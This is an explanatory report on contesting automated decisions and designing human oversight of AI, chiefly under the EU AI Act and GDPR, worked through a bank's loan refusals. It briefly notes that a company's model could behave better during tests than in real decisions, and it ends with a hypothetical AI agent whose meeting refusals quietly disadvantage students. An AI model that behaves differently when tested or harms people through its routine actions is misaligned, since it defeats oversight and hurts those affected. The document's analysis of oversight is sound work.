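A bank that chooses which counterfactual to send can avoid any that would reveal a problem with its decision. Huang and Grote would let people ask the model their own questions, which is especially important in cases of discrimination. A rejected job applicant could ask whether he would have got an interview if he had been white. If the answer is yes, he has strong grounds for challenging the rejection, even if another year of experience would also have got him an interview. Counterfactuals are more powerful here than in the loan examples because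 relying on race is itself wrong.

One question may not be enough, because a model might reject a Black woman if only her race or only her gender were changed, but accept her if both were. With five yes-or-no characteristics, there are 31 combinations of changes to test. Unlimited questions would let people reconstruct the model or infer other people's data, so the bank has to set a limit. Huang and Grote take up Vredenburgh's proposal of expert advisers, who could help people choose their questions, but admit that this would be expensive.

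*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes a more detailed version of this right. After an unfavourable decision, a person would have 30 days to request access and could run about 50 tests on the version of the model that made the decision. In one invented example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. She changes only her graduation year, from 1991 to 2011, and her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference. Regulators would also need to run surprise checks, because a company could make its model behave better during tests than in real decisions.

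Stewart supports the proposal with a survey of 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions in 19 countries. Among the cases that had ended, people with at least partial access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109 (93%), while those without access won 1 of 11. Among people with access, the quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference to how often they won.

Stewart acknowledges that these figures don't show that access to evidence causes people to win. Lawyers tend to take strong cases, and companies with damaging records may settle. One researcher coded all the cases, and in borderline ones counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. People who can do that probably have stronger cases. The argument for a right to evidence therefore rests mainly on fairness, because it is unreasonable to make a person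 prove a mistake while the other side holds all the proof.

### Causes and justifications

Górski uses a comparison to judges to support the demand for a legal justification, and not only an account of what the model did. People expect a judge to state the facts, cite the law and connect the two with an argument, not to explain which neurons fired. Judges in Poland can't justify a ruling merely by noting that an expert witness reached the same conclusion, and a bank that relies on a credit score should meet a similar standard. In earlier research that Górski cites, lawyers who saw the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP were unsure what to make of it.

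On this view, the bank should tell Marta in its letter why it may consider card utilisation, why utilisation is relevant to a loan of this kind, and how it applied that reasoning to her. She could then challenge the reasoning, for example by arguing that the bank's own lending rules treat utilisation as a minor factor.

However, a valid justification can hide the real reason for a decision. Suppose a bank's model refuses a 55-year-old a loan because of his age, but the bank tells him in writing that his debts are high for his income and that its rules allow it to refuse people on that ground. Both statements may be true. He can discover the real reason only by learning what the model would have done if he were younger, which is a question about causes. Górski concedes that technical explanations help engineers look for bugs and biases, but the engineers work for the bank or its supplier,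 and the applicant may need to look for himself.

People therefore need both accounts. The borrower learns from the causal account that his age counted against him, and from the applicable rules whether the bank was allowed to consider it. A bank should base its justification on the factors that actually led to the decision, as the Dun & Bradstreet ruling also implies. This is especially important if the bank uses a language model to draft the letter, an option Górski considers.

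### A review that can change the result

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes a good appeal as "a credible second look". For a bank in the EU that refuses loans automatically, it could work like this:

| Step | What the bank does | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tells the applicant that the decision was automated and how to contest it | Credit directive, Article 18 |
| Access to data | Gives her the data it used and corrects any mistakes | GDPR, Articles 15 and 16 |
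| Her side of the case | Lets her comment and submit new facts | GDPR, Article 22(3); credit directive, Article 18(8) |
| Review | Assigns a person who can reverse the decision | GDPR, Article 22(3); credit directive, Article 18(8) |
| Deadline | Tells her what it has done within a month, or three months in complex cases | GDPR, Article 12(3) |
| Reasoned answer | If it takes no action, gives its reasons and tells her how to complain to a regulator or go to court | GDPR, Article 12(4) |

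A bank can turn the review into a formality more easily than any other step. The EU guidelines' test for meaningful human involvement applies here too, and the reviewer must also consider anything the applicant has added. A reviewer who only enters the same data into the same model will get the same refusal. A better review would check the record, rerun the model on the corrected data, look at how close the applicant was to the threshold, and then weigh any facts the model lacked.

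The answer should address each substantial point the applicant made. If the bank wrote only "We have reviewed your application and our decision stands", Marta could not tell whether anyone had looked at her second card. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* also recommends a separate appeals unit and a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any rules the organisation changed as a result. If ten people win appeals because the same credit agency omits unused cards, the bank should correct the problem for everyone.

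The Platform Work Directive sets a shorter deadline, requiring a platform to answer a worker's challenge in writing within two weeks, according to a summary in the National Law Review.

People have weaker rights when a human makes the final decision. Article 22(3) of the GDPR doesn't apply in that case. Article 86 of the AI Act may entitle a rejected job applicant to an explanation, but it doesn't require the employer to reconsider. The applicant can still see and correct her personal data under the GDPR.

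### How often people appeal, and how often they win

Some of the best figures on appeals come from US health insurance, where insurers often require doctors to get approval before treating a patient. In 2024, patients and doctors appealed only 11.5% of refusals in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of public insurance mainly for older people. Insurers partly or fully reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. These figures cover all refusals, whether or not AI played a part.

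Some of those 885 were probably wrong too, but nobody can work out how many from these figures, because people are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case. A reversal doesn't always mean the insurer made a mistake, since the doctor may have left out a document the first time.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compares large insurers in three markets in 2025. The figures cover only non-urgent requests and aren't directly comparable with those for 2024.

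| Market | Requests refused | Appealed refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) | 14% | 47% |
| Federal marketplace plans (bought by individuals) | 18% | 43% |

Medicare Advantage may have a higher reversal rate because appeals that an insurer rejects automatically go to an independent reviewer. The other two markets have no automatic outside medical review. A federal inspector has suggested that the automatic review encourages Medicare Advantage insurers to examine appeals more carefully. The difference could have other causes, and reversal rates varied widely within Medicare Advantage, from 40% at Kaiser Permanente to more than 90% at Centene.

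A bank that receives few appeals shouldn't assume that its refusals are sound. It could have its reviewers reassess a random sample of uncontested refusals and count how many they would reverse.

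## How frameworks define human agency and oversight

Few people appeal when a bank refuses them, so a bank that waits for complaints will miss many of its system's mistakes. From December 2027, the AI Act will require providers and deployers to arrange for people to oversee high-risk systems while they are in use. The requirement goes back to ethical guidelines that linked oversight to human agency.

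### The 2019 guidelines

The *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by the European Commission's expert group, set out seven requirements. The first, "human agency and oversight", combines fundamental rights, human agency and human oversight. To protect fundamental rights, an organisation should assess the risks to them before developing a system. Human agency requires people to know enough about AI systems to deal with them and, where possible, challenge them. The group treated the right not to face a solely automated decision as central to human agency, and was also concerned about systems that influence people in ways they can hardly detect. Human oversight is meant to keep a system from undermining people's autonomy or causing other harm.

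The guidelines name three arrangements for oversight:

- Human-in-the-loop: a person can intervene in every decision. At Alice's bank, a loan officer could look at each application before the bank replies.
- Human-on-the-loop: people can intervene during the system's design and monitor it in operation. An officer could watch refusal rates and step in if they suddenly rise.
- Human-in-command: people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its effects on society, and decide when and how to use it. The bank's directors could decide not to score people who have only just moved to the country.

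The group thought that intervening in every decision was often neither possible nor desirable, and that a system needs more testing and stricter governance when people can exercise less oversight. A bank can use all three arrangements at once, but having one doesn't ensure that it has the others. For example, directors may firmly control how the bank uses its lending system without ever seeing an application.

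### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 of the AI Act turns the voluntary guidelines' section on oversight into law for high-risk systems. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, first requires providers to design a system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. A credit system that sent refusals straight to applicants and showed the bank's staff nothing would not meet this requirement.

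The purpose of human oversight under paragraph 2 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when a system is used as intended and when it is misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. A provider therefore can't neglect those requirements and rely on the people using the system, such as loan officers, to catch its mistakes.

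Under paragraph 3, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can use "either one or both" of two types of measures: those it builds into the system, where technically feasible, and those it identifies for the deployer to carry out. For a credit model, the provider might build in an alert for applicants unlike anyone in the training data, and leave it to the bank to have an experienced officer handle those alerts. A bank could therefore receive a system whose oversight depends almost entirely on the bank's own procedures, and it should find this out before signing the contract.

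Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers:

| Ability | Example for a loan officer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that scores are less reliable for recent arrivals, and notices that refusals doubled after an update |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated output | She knows that she may accept a score only because a computer produced it |
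| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that 43% is an estimated chance of repayment, and that the bank's threshold is 70% |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can approve Marta's loan after learning about the second credit card |
| Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely | She can halt automatic refusals and send new applications to colleagues |

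The provider has to enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so it can argue that some systems need less. It must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, which is a weaker duty than showing that they resist it.

The fifth ability is less straightforward to apply outside engineering. Many machines are in a safe state when they stop. But if the bank's software treats any application without a score as refused, switching off the model would harm everyone waiting for a decision. For a credit system, the safe state is to send applications to staff.

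Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which can pick someone out of a crowd by comparing faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If the law allowed a football stadium to use such a system to find banned supporters, the stadium couldn't turn someone away when only one guard had confirmed the match.

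The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This exception could remove a second check in cases where a false match leads to an arrest or deportation. But the exception depends on what the law provides, so a police force can't decide for itself that a second check would take too long.

### The deployer's staffing duty

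Article 14 mainly covers how the provider must build the system. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

The provider's and the bank's duties depend on each other. Bank officers need both software that lets them change a result and the authority to do so, which they lack if the bank disciplines them for using it.

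Article 26(2) doesn't specify a qualification, a number of overseers, a maximum caseload or how much time overseers must have, although an officer with 40 seconds for each file could reasonably argue that she lacks the necessary support. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their staff and resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures.

### The human agency that Article 14 leaves out

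Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives powers to the human overseer and none to the person being assessed. It protects that person indirectly, because oversight must aim to reduce the risks to their rights. But they can't use it to decline an automated assessment, ask for a human one or have a refusal reversed.

Other parts of the Act cover some of what the expert group meant by agency and fundamental rights. The Act bans certain manipulative systems and requires some deployers, including those that score people's credit, to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system helps to make a decision about them, and people can complain to the authorities or ask for an explanation under Article 86. The Act gives people no general right to refuse assessment by AI or to make the deployer reconsider, so Alice has to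 rely on the GDPR and the credit directive for that.

The omission causes trouble for anyone who wants to audit human agency. Buscemi and colleagues describe Article 14 as establishing "the principle of human agency and oversight" and offer seven checks for it. Three of them concern the autonomy of users:

- whether they receive clear information and can give or withhold consent
- whether they can adjust the system to their preferences
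- whether they can turn AI functions on and off

The researchers drew the consent check partly from the GDPR's rules on consent, and the other two from a manual for auditors. All three are sensible, but a bank could fail them all without breaching Article 14. They also suit a phone app better than a loan, because an applicant who can withhold consent only by giving up the loan has little real choice. All seven checks are controls, such as confirming that a manual override exists, and none tests whether overseers notice a mistake.

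### A person in every decision, or a person able to intervene

Authorities and researchers disagree about whether Article 14 requires a bank officer to approve every refusal or lets her monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong.

AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, says in its non-binding guide to Article 14 that high-risk uses usually need a person to validate every action, even if there are a great many. It advises against on-the-loop arrangements because harm to people's rights may be difficult to reverse. In one of its examples, a system proposes how much aid a family should receive, and an official checks each proposal against the family's economic and social circumstances. In another, a doctor confirms or adjusts every insulin dose that a system proposes. A doctor can do this if the system proposes a few doses a day, but requiring approval of every dose would defeat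 the purpose of a pump that adjusts the dose every few minutes.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify human involvement by its causal role in the decision. A person's involvement is constitutive if the process can't produce a decision without her, and corrective if the process runs by default but she can prevent or change the result. They compare the constitutive role to a gate and the corrective role to a switch. For example, if a loan officer goes home ill and the bank can't issue refusals until she returns, her role is constitutive. If the bank keeps issuing them while she is away, her role is corrective at most.

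Corrective involvement can happen at different times. An officer might watch refusals as they occur and stop one before it takes effect. She can do the same by checking a day's refusals in the evening, if the bank sends the letters only afterwards. If she reviews last month's refusals instead, she can improve future decisions, but it is too late to stop the ones she reviews. She could also set limits in advance, such as forbidding the system to refuse anyone whose credit record is in dispute, and revise them as she learns how the system behaves. Baum and Laux expect such limits to matter more for AI agents, which may act too quickly and too often for anyone to follow.

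For Baum and Laux, human oversight is a corrective role with extra conditions. Overseers must be prepared for the work and able to monitor the system and intervene, so that they substantially reduce the risks. An officer who approves every refusal without thinking is necessary to the decision but isn't overseeing the system. Baum and Laux conclude that well-run monitoring under Article 14 of the EU AI Act "may" protect people better than the case-by-case involvement that the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR suggests.

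This conceptual argument presents no new data and compares good monitoring with bad approval. A careful officer who reads every file might find out about Marta's second credit card, while a colleague watching refusal rates never would. But the colleague is more likely to notice a sharp rise in refusals among customers of one credit agency. Monitoring and case review reveal different mistakes, so neither is always the stronger protection.

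The disagreement is also partly about vocabulary. AESIA uses "human-on-the-loop" for intervention after a fully automated action. Baum and Laux also use it for a person who can stop the action before it takes effect, and the 2019 guidelines apply it to design and monitoring. AESIA's concern about irreversible harm is much weaker if the overseer can stop a refusal before the bank sends it. A contract that requires only a "human on the loop" could be met by very different arrangements. The contract should specify whether each decision waits for a person and, if not, how long a person has to stop it.

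Article 14 fits the second reading better, in which a person only has to be able to intervene. Overseers must be able to override the system "in any particular situation", but the article doesn't require them to examine every situation. It mentions automation bias "in particular" for systems that advise human decision-makers, which implies that other high-risk systems act without a human decision-maker. The two-person rule for biometric matches applies "in addition" to the general measures, which would be odd if every high-risk decision already needed human approval.

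The biometric rule also fits poorly with Baum and Laux's distinction. If a stadium can't act until two people have confirmed a match, their confirmation is a required step in the decision, yet the Act classifies it as human oversight. Baum and Laux say they aren't trying to interpret the Act's terms, so the example doesn't refute their distinction, but it does mean that oversight in the legal sense can sometimes be constitutive.

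Proportionality could still require a person to approve each decision where a single mistake would do serious and permanent damage. A refused loan is usually easier to correct, so live monitoring and a good appeal process might satisfy Article 14 at Alice's bank. To stay outside Article 22 of the GDPR, the bank would also need officers who genuinely consider each case.

The same officer could do both jobs, but she would then be checking a process she helps run. Baum and Laux recommend that someone independent also review overall patterns and compliance. They add that long experience with a system can reduce an overseer's independence. In their example, an intensive care clinician works with a system that predicts which patients will deteriorate, and gradually comes to assess risk the way the system does. The clinician can still override an alert, but may miss the same patients the system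 misses.

### What "effective" leaves undefined

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective oversight but gives no way to measure it. If a credit model wrongly refuses 100 people and the overseers catch 30 of the mistakes, the Act sets no threshold for judging whether that is enough. It also doesn't specify how quickly overseers must act or how many cases one person may handle. Baum and Laux point out that there is no objective standard for "safe enough", and that the effect of oversight depends on the combination of technology, person and setting.

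European standards should supply some of the detail. The European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, and its *General FAQ* includes human oversight among the subjects. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, authorities must presume that a system that follows it meets the requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's request, that presumption can extend to Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. A provider may comply in another way, but must then show that its method is good enough.

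No such standard for oversight was in place by early December 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that a quality management standard, EN 18286, took effect on 14 October. EN 18286 helps providers organise their compliance work but doesn't define effective oversight.

The oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. VDE, a German technology association, and AESIA both described an earlier plan to cover logging, transparency and oversight in one document. By May 2026 the draft of Part 1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was titled only "Logging", and oversight now has its own part. Germany's standards institute published the oversight draft on 7 August and took comments until 7 October.

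The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Approval of every decision isn't one of these categories, which suggests the drafters also read Article 14 as requiring a person who is able to intervene. Other headings cover the time available to react, overloaded overseers, tests for automation bias, and cases where real-time intervention is technically impossible. The section on biometric identification covers keeping reviewers independent of each other. This matters because a second reviewer who has seen the first one's answer may simply repeat it.

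Even with a finished standard, the bank would still have duties of its own. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the British standards body's page on the draft, says the standard is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The draft has a section on measures for deployers, but the legal presumption stops at Article 15. A bank could buy a system that fully follows the standard and still breach Article 26(2) by assigning human oversight to an untrained clerk.

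The process has drawn criticism too. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) described an exceptional procedure for urgent AI standards. If the national bodies support a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. If they use this procedure for the oversight standard, its first edition could take effect with known weaknesses. DIN also charges at least €105.20 for a copy of the draft. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

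A separate international draft, listed in DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comment until February 2026. Following its guidance wouldn't by itself create a presumption that a system complies with EU law.

### Oversight outside the AI Act

Other frameworks leave more to the organisation or the state. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, binds the countries that ratify it. South Korea's AI Basic Act places duties directly on businesses that develop high-impact AI or offer products or services that use it. The OECD's principles, NIST's framework and Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework are voluntary. Singapore's framework helps companies choose how far to involve people in a decision, and its 2020 edition distinguishes humans in the loop, over the loop and out of the loop. A person over the loop supervises the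 system and can take control if something unexpected happens, which is close to what others call "on the loop".

| Framework | Who oversees | What powers they have | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | People whom the deployer assigns | To understand, monitor, interpret, override and stop the system | During use; before any action on a biometric match |
| Council of Europe convention | Each country decides in its own law | No list of powers; oversight must be "adequate" | Throughout the system's life, according to context and risk |
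| OECD principles | The organisations and people who develop, deploy or operate the system | To override, repair or safely retire it | Throughout its life, and especially if it risks undue harm or behaves in undesirable ways |
| NIST framework | People with roles defined in the organisation's policies | To override, disengage or deactivate the system | Roles and processes set in advance; action if results don't fit the intended use |
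| South Korea's AI Basic Act | People who manage and supervise the system for the business | The act itself lists no specific powers | While the business provides high-impact AI |
| Singapore's model framework | People whom the company chooses | In the loop, to make the decision; over the loop, to take control; out of the loop, none | Depends on how likely and how severe the harm is |

The convention covers agency and oversight in separate articles. One requires countries to respect human dignity and individual autonomy, and the other requires oversight but does not specify that a person must review decisions. The convention's provisions on remedies come closer to what Alice needs, because people whose human rights an AI system significantly affects should get enough information to contest decisions based on it. The OECD's principles call for safeguards such as a "capacity for human agency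 and oversight", and a separate provision covers challenging harmful outputs.

Singapore's framework is the most practical of these for choosing a level of human oversight, because companies using it estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. Shopping recommendations can run with no human in the loop, since a bad one does the customer little harm. A medical diagnosis may need a doctor to make the final decision. Loan refusals are harder to classify, because the harm can range from going without a new kitchen to being evicted. If the lender judges severity by the average applicant, it may choose too little oversight for the applicants with the most to lose.

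## Setting up the overseer's job

The AI Act leaves Alice's bank to decide what its overseers' daily work involves. An officer who is allowed to override any refusal can still miss every mistake if her screen doesn't show the relevant facts or she has only a minute for each file.

### Who watches what

In 2025, researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany to work out what effective oversight requires. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) presents the framework that came out of the meeting, which has two layers. The task layer is the work that the AI system does or assists, the people who use the system and the rules they follow. At the bank, this means the lending decisions, the scoring model, the loan officers and their targets. The oversight layer is the people who watch the task layer for risks and step in, along with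 their tools and procedures. Because they watch more than the software, they might find that the model works well but a new daily target has made loan officers careless.

Oversight comes in three kinds. Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system or the way people use it. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. In the framework's hospital example, an AI tool checks head scans for bleeding. The radiologist who reads a scan can override the tool, senior radiologists and safety staff can suspend it, and regulators can withdraw its certification.

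A bank could assign the roles like this:

| Oversight | Who | What they watch | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Loan officers | Individual refusals, with the applicant's file and any alerts | Hold or override a refusal; pause all automatic refusals |
| Systemic | The head of credit risk, with a data analyst | Refusal rates, overrides and successful appeals, in total and by group | Suspend the model, stop using it for some applicants, or have the provider retrain it |
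| Compliance | The compliance officer, and regulators outside the bank | Audits, complaints, and whether the bank follows the provider's instructions | Forbid further use until the bank fixes a breach |

The three kinds depend on each other. An officer who finds a mistake like Marta's missing credit card needs a quick way to report it, so that the head of credit risk can look for the same mistake in other files.

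Each row also needs one person who decides, and a deputy. When Gaube and colleagues applied the framework to a hiring system, they saw a risk that responsibility would be unclear between two designated overseers, since each could leave a problem to the other.

Stopping the system should be easier than restarting it. In the table, any loan officer can pause automatic refusals, and the bank could require the head of credit risk to approve a restart. AESIA recommends having both a way to switch a system off immediately and a plan for keeping the service running. The bank's plan has to cover who will assess applications while the model is off, or officers will hesitate to stop it.

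According to the framework, overseers can act on a problem only if the information is available, they notice it, interpret it correctly and are able to intervene, and intervention is feasible at that moment. Marta's case could go wrong at any of these points. The screen might show 55% utilisation without listing the cards behind the figure, or list them on a page that nobody opens. The officer might see that a card is missing but not realise that it changes the result. She might lack permission to correct the record, or the letter might already be in the post.

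### Which cases to review

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, observed 12 people with grading experience as they checked an AI model's marks on 82 exam answers. Participants had 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the model's, but they soon found this inefficient and realised they could not finish in time.

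Participants then preferred to check only some answers, such as unusual ones, those with no marks or full marks, and those where a lost mark would make a student fail. Some also suggested checking whichever answers were easiest or most fun. The study recorded what participants did and wanted, but not how many wrong marks they found, and none of the participants worked in a bank. Still, the study gives banks a good reason to set the rule for choosing cases themselves, because officers with too many files may start picking the easy ones.

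| What officers review | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every refusal | Someone considers each applicant before the letter goes out | It costs the most, and people find it hard to stay alert during repetitive work |
| Flagged refusals, such as those near the threshold | Officers spend their time where the bank expects mistakes | They miss mistakes that nobody expected |
| A random sample | The bank learns how often the system is wrong overall | Most wrong refusals go out unchecked |

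A rule that flagged only borderline scores would have missed Marta's refusal, because the model gave her a 43% chance of repayment, far below the 70% threshold. An alert for conflicts between the credit agency's record and her bank statements might have caught the mistake. A bank that can't review every refusal should use several kinds of flag and also review a random sample of unflagged refusals to find out what the flags miss. It also needs a legal basis under Article 22 of the GDPR for the refusals that nobody reviews, since those are solely automated.

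### How many people it takes

Suppose a large bank's system proposes 600 refusals a day, and a careful review takes 4 minutes. Reviewing all of them takes

> 600 × 4 minutes = 2,400 minutes = 40 hours

If each reviewer has 6 productive hours a day, the bank needs 7 reviewers, not counting cover for holidays and illness. Two reviewers would have only 12 hours a day between them, or 72 seconds per case. That is enough time to read the score and the main reason, but hardly enough to compare a credit record with bank statements.

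Two reviewers can give 180 cases the full 4 minutes. The bank would do better to review those properly than to claim that someone checks all 600. Each day it might choose 140 flagged cases and 40 at random, which would give it 800 random cases over 20 working days. If 5% of refusals are wrong, about 40 of those 800 will be mistakes, which is enough for a rough estimate of the error rate, provided the officers recognise them.

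The bank should time experienced officers on real files to find out how long a careful review takes, rather than divide the available hours by the number of cases. It also needs a plan for sudden increases in refusals. If a faulty update doubled them to 1,200 a day, 7 reviewers would have about 2 minutes for each, just when the system most needed checking. The bank could hold every refusal selected for review until an officer has dealt with it, and pause the model if the queue gets too long.

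### What the officer sees, and when

The bank can show officers the model's score before or after they form their own view. Showing it first is faster and directs attention to whatever the model flagged as unusual, but the officer may then look for reasons to agree. If she judges first, her view is independent and the bank can record each disagreement. But she has to do the whole assessment herself and then compare it with the model's score, which participants in the grading study found inefficient.

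A reasonable compromise is for officers to judge randomly sampled cases before seeing the score, because the bank wants an independent check there, but to see the score first in flagged cases, because they need to know what caused the flag. The bank should then test whether this arrangement helps officers catch mistakes.

Faas and colleagues also asked their participants to design a screen for the job. Two of the four groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each answer and provided only one for finishing the whole task. With a button on every answer, people tend to go back to marking everything. Leaving out these buttons suits an officer who monitors a stream of decisions, but it would be a mistake at a bank that relies on officers to approve every refusal, because the bank needs a deliberate decision in each case.

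Other suggestions would transfer more easily to lending:

- filters that group similar cases, so that an officer can look at all refusals based on a disputed record
- the system's average confidence for each type of case, which may reveal its weak areas better than a figure for each decision
- immediate feedback on how a correction changes the overall results

Warnings about poor input can be as useful as information about the model. In the framework's hiring example, the system transcribes and scores video interviews. It warns the hiring manager if the sound is bad or the transcript probably contains many errors, so she can ignore the score and assess the applicant herself. A bank could warn loan officers about an old or incomplete credit record. But too many false alarms would lead overseers to ignore the warnings, and a badly calibrated confidence figure could lead them to trust an unreliable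 score.

Some participants wanted the AI to seem more like a colleague. One group gave it a human-like name and face, and another added a penguin that danced when a student had answered well. Faas and colleagues accept that such features could make the work more pleasant but warn that they may increase bias.

### Recording, training and protection

AESIA advises recording both the action the system proposed and the one the person took. The bank should also record the officer's reason, chosen from a short list such as "wrong data" or "new facts from the applicant", with space for details. The head of credit risk can then count the reasons and trace a repeated mistake to its source. If officers have to write a paragraph to override a refusal but only click once to accept it, the form will discourage overrides. The bank can reduce this imbalance by also asking officers to give reasons for a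 sample of the refusals they accept.

Training should cover the system's limits, the officer's powers and the procedure for using them. AESIA recommends testing staff on what they have learned and paying special attention to training when a new version is introduced. It also suggests exercises in which the system is set up to produce wrong outputs that staff must spot and correct. A bank could use applicants' files that omit a credit card or include someone else's debts. These exercises should run in a separate test environment, because a planted error in the live system could harm a real applicant.

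Officers also need to keep up their own skills. Gaube and colleagues point out that people who rely on AI may get too little practice to judge its work. Officers would get some of that practice by assessing the random sample before they see the score.

The bank's incentives can undo all of this. According to research cited by Faas and colleagues, an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over her own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. A target for files per hour weakens that intention by rewarding officers who accept the score quickly.

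A bank can protect its officers by leaving override rates out of their appraisals and letting them take longer over difficult files. It should judge an override by what the officer knew at the time, even if the borrower later defaults. Requiring a minimum number of overrides would be just as harmful as setting a limit, since officers would reverse sound decisions to reach it. Instead, a senior colleague could review a few of each officer's overrides and acceptances and discuss them with the officer.

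### Blame without power

If the job is badly designed, the overseer may take the blame for mistakes she could not have prevented. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. But a "moral crumple zone" protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and the operators' other readings suggested there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted.

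Newspapers blamed human error. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made the accident worse, but they acted on wrong information, in a control room that other people had designed, at a plant whose managers had ignored repeated problems with clogged filters. A few well-known accidents show that investigators who stop at the last person to touch the controls can miss causes that others could have fixed, though they can't establish how often operators are blamed unfairly.

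At a bank, the last person would be the officer who approved Marta's refusal. If the officer had 72 seconds and a screen that didn't list the cards, the bank should hold responsible the managers who set the caseload and chose the screen. If the officer had enough time and ignored a clear warning, she bears some of the responsibility. The bank should be able to tell which happened from its records of what the officer saw and how long she had.

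### Review in name only

Having a human reviewer can help a bank's reputation even if the reviewer lacks the time or power to do the job well. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to companies using the phrase "human in the loop" to make AI systems seem safe. They call this "humanwashing", after "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are.

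The phrase "in the loop" makes sense for a remotely controlled robot, which sends sensor information to a person and receives her instructions. It is less informative about a lending decision, where a person might be "in the loop" if she assesses every file, approves refusals in batches or just receives a weekly report.

Companies also have a legal reason to exaggerate a person's role, because Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Ben Green, whose work Wilson and colleagues cite, argues that oversight rules can make matters worse by letting public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm. This is a serious objection to relying on oversight to make up for a bad system's flaws, but a weaker one when there is evidence of what the reviewers achieve.

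Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the overseer is supposed to have, and whether anyone has evidence of it. An outsider could ask a bank how many cases each reviewer handles in a day, what she sees, when she can intervene, and how many decisions she has changed. The caseload alone may be enough to cast doubt on the review. If a bank says that two people carefully review 600 refusals a day, the claim is hard to believe, because in an eight-hour day each would have less than two minutes per case.

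### When an agent acts too fast to check

Even a well-staffed team may be unable to review every action of an AI agent. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the leader of a research group. It declines meetings for sensible reasons, such as a full diary. But over a week, most of the declined requests come from students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader would never have chosen this result, but she wouldn't see the problem in any single refusal.

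If she approved every action, she would lose the benefit of having an agent. If she only reviewed the totals afterwards, some students would already have gone without help. The proposed solution is to do more of the oversight in advance, by writing a "normative agenda" that sets out what the agent should pursue and within what limits. It has four kinds of content. Suppose a bank uses an agent to collect documents from loan applicants and close incomplete applications:

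| Part of the agenda | What the bank might write |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Complete each file, and put accuracy before speed |
| Authorisation boundaries | The agent may email applicants and ask for payslips, but may not contact employers or refuse a loan |
| Considerations | People with irregular incomes may need longer to find their documents |
| Escalation triggers | Hand the case to an officer if the applicant disputes a record, or if closures rise sharply in one group |

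The overseer then repeatedly specifies the agenda, lets the agent run, inspects what it did and revises the agenda. If she finds that most of the applications the agent closed came from self-employed people, she might extend their deadline and require an officer to approve those closures. The escalation triggers keep people involved during the run, so this method supplements real-time oversight.

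Writing the agenda down is not enough to make an agent follow it. Developers can train the agent to respond to the reasons in the agenda, build limits into how it makes decisions, and restrict it from outside, for example by blocking its access to the refusal system. Outside restrictions are especially valuable for the most serious actions because they work even if the agent misunderstands its instructions.

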